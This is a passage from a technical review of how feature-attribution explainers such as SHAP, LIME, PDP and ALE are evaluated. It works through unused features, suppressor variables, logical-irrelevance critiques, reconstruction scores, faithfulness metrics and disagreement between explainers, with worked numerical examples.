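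LIME draws each feature independently, so the slope it fits to an unused feature is only sampling noise. If the running example $2x_1 + 3x_2^2$ also had an unused feature $x_3$ with the same range as the others, the slope for $x_3$ would have a standard error of about 0.02 with 5,000 samples and the default width. At $x_3 = 0.5$, LIME would typically attribute about 0.01 to it, compared with true terms of 1 and 0.75 for the other two features.

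The contribution MAPLE assigns to an unused feature depends on the data. It is exactly 0 if MAPLE's feature selection drops the feature. Otherwise it can be nonzero, because MAPLE fits its regression to real rows, where features are related. For example, suppose the model computes $3x_1^2$ and the table also has a column $x_2$ that always equals $x_1^2$. A slope of 3 on $x_2$ and 0 on $x_1$ then reproduces every output exactly. MAPLE would probably also rank $x_2$ first, since its ranking favours monotone effects. The explanation would have the right total but attribute it to a feature the model does not use.

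### Unused features in the generated formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer varied the share of unused features in their generated formulas over five levels. At the highest level, 95%, a formula with 1,024 features uses about 50 of them.

This design makes it hard to isolate the effect of unused features, because the generator sets the number of interactions as a share of the *used* features. At the highest interaction setting with 1,024 features, the formula has 512 interactions if it uses all of them, but only about 26 if 95% are unused. Raising the unused share gives an explainer more chances to assign false credit, but it also simplifies the formula, so a drop in error would not show that the explainer was good at ignoring unused features.

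A cleaner test would keep the formula fixed and add columns. For the running example at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the cosine distances from the true terms would be as follows, ignoring sampling noise:

| Explainer's output | No unused features | 38 unused features (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw PDP readings | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| LIME, default width | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| SHAP with true means added back | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding irrelevant features makes the raw PDP readings much worse because each unused feature adds a reading of $\bar F = 1$, which centring would remove. LIME also gets worse because its default kernel widens with the number of columns.

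Carmichael and Scheirer count an explained effect as 0 if all of its estimated contributions are within a tolerance of 0. They write that this is fairer and tends to favour the explainers when there are unused features. But the rule does not help all explainers equally. For the tolerance they refer to NumPy's `allclose`, whose default is $10^{-8}$. At that setting the rule removes little more than rounding errors. Exact marginal SHAP and centred PDP make only rounding errors on an unused feature, so the rule counts their effects as exactly 0. LIME's sampling noise is about a million times larger than the tolerance, so the rule does not help LIME. MAPLE does not need the rule for the features it drops.

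### Suppressors

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, blood pressure also rises with age, and the disease is equally common at all ages. Age alone is then useless for predicting the disease. But a model that is given a patient's age can subtract the age-related part of the blood pressure reading, which leaves a better indicator of the disease. A feature that helps in this way, as age does here, is called a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use blood pressure and age as an example and argue that suppressors are widespread in real data. Lighting in photographs, for instance, could be one.

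Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a very simple version. The outcome $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $\eta$ is noise that is independent of $z$, and the features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The model $F(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. In this example, $\eta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For a patient with the disease ($z = 1$) and $\eta = 2$, the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1.

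| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, centred PDP | 3 | −2 |
| LIME without bins, slope × value | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Average output over rows with the same feature value | 0.64 | 0 |
| Covariance between the feature and the output | 1 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP, centred PDP and LIME all return the model's own terms. Conditional SHAP also credits the suppressor, but less than they do. Knowing $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing $x_1 = 3$ alone raises it only to 0.64, because a high reading could also come from $\eta$. Adding $x_2$ removes this ambiguity and raises the expected output by another 0.36, and $x_2$ gets half of that increase. For another patient with the disease, whose input is $(-1, -2)$, conditional SHAP gives 0.38 to $x_1$ and 0.62 to the suppressor.

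Only the last two methods in the table assign zero attribution to the suppressor. Averaging the output over rows with the same $x_2$ does so because it mixes in the effects of correlated features, which was a weakness when recovering an additive model's terms. Haufe and colleagues introduced the covariance method in earlier work and call its result a *pattern*.

Wilming and colleagues then derive the same kind of result for two features whose noise is only partly correlated. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise and $c$ is its correlation, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor a weight of $-cs_1/s_2$ times the weight of $x_1$. In their example, $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, so the two weights are almost equal in size. The best classifier is right 87% of the time with $x_1$ alone and 97% of the time with both features, although $x_2$ alone is no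 better than chance. If $x_1$ is noisier, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of $x_1$, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

An earlier benchmark had given similar results. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated images from a pattern that depends on the class, a distracting pattern that does not, and noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and checked whether each explainer highlighted only pixels associated with the class. Most of the methods they tested, which included LIME and SHAP, did not distinguish these pixels from suppressors.

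### Should an explainer report a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues treat credit for a suppressor as a failure. They require the *statistical association property*, which means that an explainer may give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue from how people use explanations. A doctor who sees "age" ranked highly may conclude that the disease depends on age, or, knowing that it does not, that the model is broken. A scientist may follow up a false lead. Testing the feature by deleting it would not expose the problem, because accuracy does fall, by 10 percentage points after retraining in the example with partly correlated noise.

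One reply is that a faithful explainer has to report the suppressor, because the model uses it. In the example, the model's terms are 3 and −2, so an explainer that returned 0 for $x_2$ would fail any comparison with the known formula. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs may need exactly that. But they object that people usually want explanations for purposes that also require knowing how the data arose. They seem right about this, and the point applies equally to additive models that anyone can read. Showing the doctor the formula $x_1 - x_2$ would not tell her that age is unrelated to the disease.

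However, the association property can exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose two genes are each present with probability 1/2, independently of each other, and a disease occurs exactly when one is present without the other. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. An explainer with the property would have to give both genes zero importance. Yet Haufe and colleagues list the discovery of unknown genetic interactions among people's hopes for explanation methods. An explainer that always returned 0 would also have the property, which is why Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient.

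Part of the disagreement comes from the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between a person's features and the values entered into the algorithm. In the example, if $\eta$ rises by 1, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If somebody mistakenly enters a value for $x_2$ that is 1 too high, the output falls by 1. Marginal SHAP describes the second kind of change but is easily misread as describing the first.

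This misreading could cause harm when the feature is a protected characteristic. Wilming and colleagues (2021) describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the sex-specific level has a non-zero weight on sex, so SHAP gives sex a non-zero value. But that weight is what makes the model's output independent of sex. If an auditor had the feature removed because of its SHAP value, the model would become less accurate and its output would depend on sex.

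### Logical irrelevance

Huang and Marques-Silva have a more basic objection to SHAP, which does not involve the data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines relevance logically. A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing them at their values in the input guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency, and irrelevant otherwise.

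A small example shows how SHAP can contradict this standard. A bank approves all existing customers and approves new customers only if they pass three checks. For a new customer who passes all three, the checks are sufficient for approval, since anyone who passes them is approved, new or not. No smaller set of features is sufficient, and no minimal sufficient set includes being new. The checks are therefore relevant, and being new is logically irrelevant.

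Now let each of the four yes/no features be independent and equally likely to be true, and code approval as 1. The SHAP value of "new customer" is the average of its effects in the four positions at which it can enter:

| Checks already present | Approval rate before adding "new" | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | −0.4375 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
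| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is −0.266. The three checks share the remainder equally, at 0.234 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value. With fewer than four such features, a yes/no classifier cannot produce this kind of reversal.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) contains a case with the same structure, a decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature out of four has the largest absolute Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four problems: an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero value, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one, a relevant feature can have a value of 0, and all of these can occur in the same explanation. If the output can be any number, two features are enough for them to occur together. For example, a model could return 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and 4 when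 both features are 0. At the input $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone fixes the output at 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the SHAP values are 0 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values can mislead decision makers about which features matter. *A Refutation* proves that misrankings exist for yes/no functions with any number of variables (except the smallest cases, going by the count above). The proof does not establish how common misrankings are, and the paper leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

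### Was SHAP meant to measure this?

The SHAP value of −0.266 for being new is calculated correctly. SHAP measures how a feature moves the average output, and the value is negative because the bank's rule approves new customers less often. This applicant was approved despite being new, and the SHAP value does not show which facts guaranteed that approval.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate and reject an argument based on the sign of a feature's SHAP value. They write that the irrelevant feature in their decision tree plays no role in either setting or changing the prediction. That is true of the prediction for that one input, but SHAP compares the input with a background population, in which the feature does affect predictions. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva states the premise behind the criticism, which is that Shapley values should be closely connected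 to the features that a logical analysis selects if they capture relative importance correctly. Anyone who rejects that premise can accept all the examples and keep using SHAP.

The two standards can conflict on an additive model. Suppose a classifier computes the score $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$ from three yes/no features and accepts whenever the score exceeds 2.5. At the input $(1, 1, 0)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees acceptance, and $x_2$ is logically irrelevant. But the $x_2$ term in the score is 2, or 1 after centring if yes and no are equally common. An explainer that reports 0 for $x_2$ is therefore wrong under a white-box check on the score, even though 0 is the only correct value under the logical standard.

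The criticism is valid against a common way of reading SHAP. If a rejected applicant asks what to change, a ranking by absolute SHAP value can put a feature at the top that could not have made any difference. The logical standard also has a drawback here. It lets the other features take any values, including combinations that no real applicant has, so one impossible applicant is enough to make a set of features insufficient.

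Changing the value function can satisfy the logical standard while keeping Shapley's formula. Set $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. If adding feature $i$ makes an insufficient set sufficient, some minimal sufficient set must contain $i$, so $i$ is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes $v$ and gets 0, while every relevant feature gets a positive value. In the bank example, each check gets 1/3 and being new gets 0.

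These values have no direction and are not in units of the model's output, so they cannot recover known effects. In the running example, $2x_1 + 3x_2^2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, only fixing both features guarantees the exact output. Each feature would get a value of 1/2, even if the first coefficient were 200 instead of 2.

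## Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations

When nobody knows a model's true effects, a tester can still check whether an explanation is good enough to predict the model's output. The tester reads each feature's explained effect at a new input, adds the readings to the model's average output, and compares the total with what the model returns. If $c_j$ is the explainer's centred curve for feature $j$, the rebuilt prediction is

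$$g(x) = \bar F + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Selbæk and Hammer score it on held-out rows by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(F(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F(x))}.$$

A score of 1 means the curves reproduce the model's predictions perfectly, 0 means they do no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative score means they do worse. The tester fits only the overall level, because a flexible model trained on the curves could correct errors in a bad explanation, and the score would then partly reflect those corrections.

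### What a good total can hide

If the features are independent, errors in different curves cannot cancel. With $f_j$ for the model's centred main effects, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F - g)^2\big] = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[(f_j - c_j)^2\big] + \text{the variance of the interactions}.$$

A score near 1 therefore means that every important curve is about right, but the curve for a weak effect can still be wrong. If an effect accounts for 1% of the model's variance, turning its curve upside down lowers the score by only 0.04.

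When features are correlated, errors in an explanation can cancel. Suppose the model computes $F = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.9. An explanation that splits the credit equally, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, scores 0.95. One that gives all the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use, still scores 0.80. As on the additive models, an explanation can predict the output well without being faithful.

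A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may contain interactions that one-feature curves cannot capture. Selbæk and Hammer therefore compare scores with the share of the model's variance that is additive. That share is an upper limit on the score only if the features are independent. On their real data, 48% of the scores for explainers other than PDP exceeded the estimated share.

The test also assumes that readers add up curves without mistakes. In a user study by Tan and colleagues, participants saw five additive curves for a model of bicycle rentals. Only a third of the participants correctly worked out how the prediction changed when the temperature rose from 15 to 20.

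### Getting curves from SHAP and LIME

PDP and ALE already return curves, but SHAP and LIME return one number per feature for each input they explain. Selbæk and Hammer convert these numbers as follows:

1. Explain a sample of training rows. For LIME, multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean.
2. Sort the rows into 20 bins by the value of one feature, with about the same number of rows in each.
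3. Average that feature's explained contributions within each bin.
4. Join the averages with straight lines, keep the curve flat beyond the outermost ones, and centre it.

A simpler method looks tempting for SHAP. To predict at a new input, one could take the SHAP totals of nearby training rows, average them with weights $w_i$ that favour the closest rows, and add the base value. But the SHAP values of a row always add up to the model's output minus the base value, so

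$$\bar F + \sum_i w_i \sum_j \phi_j(x^{(i)}) = \sum_i w_i\, F(x^{(i)}).$$

The right-hand side only interpolates the model's own outputs and contains no SHAP values. In the running example, $2x_1 + 3x_2^2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, replacing the correct values 1 and −0.25 with 100 and −99.25 would not change the prediction. The method also reproduces the training rows perfectly whatever the explanation, which can look like overfitting by SHAP.

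Interpolating LIME's local models is a meaningful test because each model is a function with its own slopes. The interpolation gave an $R^2$ of 0.463 on the real data, lower than the 0.540 for LIME's curves.

### Scores on 13 real data sets

The real data sets, eight for classification and five for regression, have between 270 and 8,192 rows. Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits of each, and explained the classifiers on the probability scale. They also built nine synthetic designs with 2,000 rows and eight normally distributed features. Five have independent features and differ in the strength of their interactions, and four have correlated features.

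The paper reports 2,000 evaluation cells (25 data sets × four model families × 20 splits). The 22 data sets in the study would give only 1,760. The other three are probably the ones the paper mentions excluding.

The table shows the average $R^2$ on the real data. The second row shows the result after shuffling the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but destroys their link to the feature's values. The third row shows the result after multiplying each curve by a coefficient fitted to the model's outputs.

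| | SHAP | ALE | PDP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| Shuffled curves | −0.416 | −0.741 | −0.654 | −0.218 |
| Rescaled curves | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.762 |

The collapse after shuffling shows that the test responds to the content of the curves. LIME's score falls least because its curves are the flattest, and the penalty for shuffling is roughly proportional to the variance of the curves. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that LIME is more robust. Rescaling also helps LIME most because its curves are too flat but mostly the right shape.

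Rescaling also shrinks SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the heights of the curves rather than their shapes. The difference between ALE and PDP is too small to be statistically reliable. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that ALE gains from handling correlation better and loses about as much when features interact.

### A control without any explanation

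The binning step might favour SHAP. To check, Selbæk and Hammer used the same bins without an explainer, averaging the model's output over the rows in each bin for each feature. They then rescaled the resulting curves, because each curve includes the effects of correlated features and adding the curves without rescaling would count those effects repeatedly.

This control scored 0.781, higher than rescaled LIME's 0.762, although they write that it loses to every explanation method. ALE's lead over the control is not statistically reliable ($p = 0.08$), and even SHAP is only 0.042 ahead. A rescaled score of about 0.8 is therefore weak evidence for an explainer, since the control scores nearly as high without one.

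The control also doesn't show where SHAP's lead comes from. For $F = x_1x_2$ with standard normal features of correlation 0.8, the marginal SHAP value of $x_1$ is $(x_1x_2 - 0.8)/2$. Averaged over rows with the same $x_1$, it becomes $0.4(x_1^2 - 1)$. The two SHAP curves together score 0.92, while the flat PDP curves score 0. The SHAP values contain the interaction, but it takes averaging over real rows to turn it into a useful curve. The control without an explainer produces a curve of the same shape, so after rescaling it would score exactly as well as SHAP.

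This cannot fully explain SHAP's lead, because ALE gives the same curves as SHAP in the example but trailed it by 0.085 on the real data.

For the tree models, Selbæk and Hammer also compared marginal SHAP with a version meant to be conditional. The scores differed by less than 0.001. Either the two versions gave similar curves, or they divided the credit among the features differently and the differences cancelled out in the total.

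### The ranking reverses when features are independent

PDP beat SHAP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, but SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real data sets.

The first result follows from the theorem that PDP curves are the best additive summary of a model when its features are independent. Averaged SHAP values estimate the same curves in that case, so SHAP can do worse than PDP only through estimation error, and a gap of 0.005 is about as large as expected.

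Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends only on how dependent the features are on each other. The theory makes this plausible, but real data sets differ from the synthetic ones in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare SHAP with PDP on the synthetic designs while increasing only the correlation between features.

They did use those designs to measure how much PDP gains from rescaling, which in theory is nothing if the features are independent. The table gives the gain as a percentage of the original $R^2$:

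| Correlation | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

At a correlation of 0.85, the original PDP curves scored 0.541 for the neural network and 0.905 for the random forest, so the network's score had much more room to improve.

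Selbæk and Hammer suggest an explanation, which they say they have not tested. PDP evaluates models at unrealistic feature combinations, where a tree ensemble can only return values close to those it learned from data, whereas networks and support vector machines extrapolate and may return values that are far too high or too low. This would distort the heights of the PDP curves for networks and support vector machines, and a multiplier can correct that distortion.

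Other simulations support the claim about networks. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, repeated Apley's experiment with 50 small networks and got the same result for PDP and ALE. Additive curves fitted directly to the networks' outputs also stayed close to the true effects. But the PDP curve for Apley's regression tree was badly distorted too, so bounded outputs alone do not prevent this distortion in trees.

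A large gain from rescaling can serve as a quick warning that features are dependent. It does not measure how dependent they are, since the gain was 59% for one model and 4% for another on the same data. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers scores by only 1–2% at correlations typical of real tabular data. On their real data, however, rescaling raised PDP's average score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%.

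The real-data averages leave out one of PDP's worst failures. Selbæk and Hammer removed the data set `magic_telescope` because PDP's reconstruction of one support vector machine was so poor that it dominated every average. They acknowledge that this also removed evidence for their own argument.

### Distilled curves on five data sets

Tan and colleagues had made a similar comparison on five data sets, using networks of the same size as the large one in their formula test and including distilled explanations. An early version of their work, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), reports the root-mean-square error in reproducing the networks' outputs. The units differ between data sets, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

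| | Bicycle rentals | Loans | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Distilled, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| PDP | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradient × value | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The distilled curves have the smallest errors on every data set. Tan and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because distillation chooses its curves to minimise this very error on the training rows. The other methods are not fitted to this task. A distilled explanation can lose this advantage only if it overfits or its curves are too inflexible. Asashiba and colleagues recommend checking for overfitting on new data. In their example, a fitted summary with pairwise interactions left 0.12% of a network's variance unexplained on the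 training rows and 0.53% on test rows.

Distillation therefore shows how closely an additive summary can match the model's predictions, which helps in interpreting the other scores. For bicycle rentals, PDP and SHAP come close to the distilled curves, so most of their error must come from interactions in the network. For example, demand peaks at rush hour on working days and around midday at weekends, and no single curve for the hour can show both patterns. For loans, the distilled curves have less than half the error of PDP, so a much better additive summary exists than PDP's.

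But the most accurate summary need not divide the credit correctly between correlated features, such as the two temperatures in the bicycle data.

SHAP's lead over PDP disappears on these networks. PDP was better on two data sets, SHAP was better on two, and they tied on the fifth. Tan and colleagues turned SHAP values into curves by averaging them separately for each distinct feature value. This gives noisier curves than using 20 bins, so the averaging method may explain some of the difference. SHAP's clearest win was on Magic, apparently the same telescope data that Selbæk and Hammer excluded.

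The later version of the study scores explanations against the original labels instead. Distilled curves were again generally the most accurate additive explanations, but accuracy on the labels is a worse test of faithfulness. On the pneumonia data, averaged SHAP predicted the labels slightly better than the distilled trees did (82.31 against 82.24, where 100 is perfect), although it reproduced the network less well. Both scored higher than the network itself, which scored 82.18.

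Tan and colleagues also report that individual SHAP values predict bicycle rentals with an error of 0.37, compared with 1.02 for the averaged curves, and conclude that SHAP excels at local explanation. But individual SHAP values add up to the network's output by construction, so the 0.37 error measures the network's accuracy.

High scores on labels were easy to reach in Selbæk and Hammer's classification results. The SHAP curves scored 0.895, close to the models' average of 0.917, but a linear model that used no explanation scored 0.883, ahead of both ALE and LIME. An additive spline model trained on the labels scored 0.900. They argue that an accurate black box with explanations therefore loses little compared with an interpretable model. This comparison does not account for the fact that the spline model's curves are its exact computation, while the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the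 black box's variance.

### Testing the quality metrics on damaged explanations

Other metrics are also meant to identify the better of two explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them, and their own $R^2$, on pairs where the better explanation is known. They damaged each explanation by adding noise to its curves or shuffling them, and recorded the fraction of pairs in which each metric rated the original better. Chance is 0.5. Noise levels are in multiples of each curve's standard deviation.

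| Metric | What it rewards | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Contributions that match the output change when groups of features are set to their means | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Reconstruction $R^2$ | Curves that add up to the model's output | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that barely change when the input changes slightly | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
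| Infidelity | Contributions that predict the effect of small random changes | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | Credit concentrated on few features (Gini index) | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | Credit concentrated on few features (entropy) | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

The damaged version usually scored better on sparseness and complexity. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark that includes both metrics, defines complexity as the entropy of the features' shares of the total contribution, where lower is better. If two features correctly get contributions of 1 each, the entropy is 0.69. If noise changes the contributions to 1.8 and 0.2, the entropy falls to 0.33, so the wrong explanation scores better. Neither metric was designed to measure faithfulness, which is easy to forget when a benchmark lists them beside metrics that were.

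Infidelity handles noise but usually prefers shuffled curves to the originals. Its formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the list of contributions and $I$ a random change to the input. Selbæk and Hammer point out that shuffling preserves the sizes of the contributions, which is mostly what infidelity tests.

A more specific reason may be that infidelity multiplies $\phi$ by a small change in the input, which treats $\phi$ as a list of slopes. For the effect $2x$, the slope is 2 everywhere, so shuffling the contributions does not change their average mismatch with the slope. If an effect rises steeply and then levels off, the contributions are largest where the slope is smallest, and shuffling even reduces the mismatch. Infidelity is therefore the wrong metric for contributions, though it may be a reasonable one for slopes.

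Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue more generally that such metrics are based on different interpretations of what an explanation implies about the model. They prove that infidelity and two common deletion metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Max-sensitivity's good result depends on the kind of damage. Noise and shuffling make curves jagged, so the explanation jumps when the input changes slightly. Turning every curve upside down would make the explanation completely wrong without changing max-sensitivity, and an explanation that always returned 0 would get a perfect score.

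Faithfulness correlation and $R^2$ both compare the explanation with the model's output, and the test found no statistically significant difference between them. Selbæk and Hammer concede that damaging the curves may favour a metric that uses curves.

An earlier test used random scores as the bad explanations. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six metrics on text classifiers. For the language model BERT, the best metric measured how far the predicted class's probability fell after the highest-scored words were removed. It rated the real explanation above the random one 77% of the time. The worst metric checked only whether removing the top word changed the predicted class, and it rated the real explanation higher 8% of the time. Most of its comparisons were probably ties rather than wins for the random scores,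 because removing one word rarely changes the class.

A metric that ranks explanations well may still be unreliable as an absolute score. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied four metrics to explanations that should have scored perfectly. Faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 instead of 1, and infidelity averaged 5.99 instead of 0, with values as high as 481.

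## What disagreement between explainers implies

Most models have no known formula, so users often run several explainers on one prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one explainer to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree. They mainly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different explainers are not directly comparable.

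Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. The table shows their values for the running example, $2x_1 + 3x_2^2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the SHAP values are $(1, -0.25)$ and the gradient is $(2, 3)$. The first four measures use only the top $k$ features by absolute attribution, and here $k = 2$.

| Measure | Definition | SHAP against gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both explanations have in common | 1 |
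| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 |

The two explanations differ in almost every respect, but both are correct. A small increase in $x_2$ raises the output faster than a small increase in $x_1$, and the term $3x_2^2$ is 0.25 below its average. Comparing ranks instead of values removes the difference in units, but one ranking is still based on how fast the output changes and the other on how far each term is from its average.

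### How common disagreement is

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole image segments, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

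Some of these measures are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. The COMPAS comparison used each explainer's top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. The relatively high feature agreement on these data is therefore weak evidence that the explainers agreed.

On the tabular datasets, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair returns slopes, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature, while the second returns amounts, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the output. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make the true explanation harder to find, and disagreement was indeed similar or stronger for the neural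 network than for logistic regression. But the log-odds of a logistic regression are a sum of linear terms, so much of the disagreement for that model probably comes from comparing slopes with amounts.

In an online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, and in 68% of their responses they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. Their reasons for relying on one explanation over the other often had little to do with the model: its method had better theory or was more recent (33%), it matched their intuition (32%), or LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky because, in the pneumonia case, it would have favoured an explanation that hid the model's flaw.

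Fourteen of the paper's participants had encountered disagreement between explainers in their own work. Seven described arbitrary personal rules of thumb for resolving it and five had no method, which together account for 86% of the responses. The other two suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the disagreement by describing eight explainers as versions of one procedure. Each looks for the linear function $g$ that best approximates the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

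$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ is a loss. The explainers differ only in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$. SmoothGrad adds normal noise to the input and matches gradients, and it approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME and Kernel SHAP both set random groups of features to zero and match outputs, but weight the groups differently.

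On a linear model with weights $w_j$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME that adds normal noise to the input) return $w_j$. The other five methods return $w_jx_j$. Han and colleagues count $w_jx_j$ as a failure to recover the model, and recommend methods that return $w_j$ when the features are continuous. This is good advice for anyone who wants slopes, but anyone who wants each feature's contribution to the prediction needs $w_jx_j$.

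They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear function over all inputs. In the running example, no linear function can keep its error below 1.5 everywhere on $[-1, 1]$. The tangent plane at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is almost exact nearby but is off by 6.75 at $x_2 = -1$. This lower bound on the error is zero if the explanation can take the same form as the model. Curves can represent an additive model exactly, so one set of curves is correct in every neighbourhood.

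The choice of neighbourhood also affects evaluations. Han and colleagues trained a network on life-expectancy data and perturbed the features that each explainer ranked lowest, expecting little change in the output. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the perturbation set features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the perturbation added small amounts of noise.

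### Finding the cause of a disagreement

PDP and marginal SHAP are a useful pair for diagnosis because both return amounts in units of the output. The argument has three premises:

1. On a model with main effects only, a centred PDP reading is the effect minus its mean.
2. On the same model, so is the marginal SHAP value.
3. Both explainers use the same output scale and background rows, and estimation adds no error.

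The two explainers therefore return the same number for every feature at every input. If they disagree, either the model contains interactions or premise 3 fails. The argument does not require independent features. Dependence can cause disagreement only if one of the explainers accounts for it, as conditional SHAP does.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Different conventions | Explain the same output scale with the same background rows, centre the curves, and convert slopes into amounts. |
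| Estimation noise | Rerun both explainers with new random seeds and more samples. If the gap stays the same, sampling noise did not cause it. |
| Interactions | For a suspect pair, compute $g_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$ on the background rows. Any value beyond rounding error is an interaction. |
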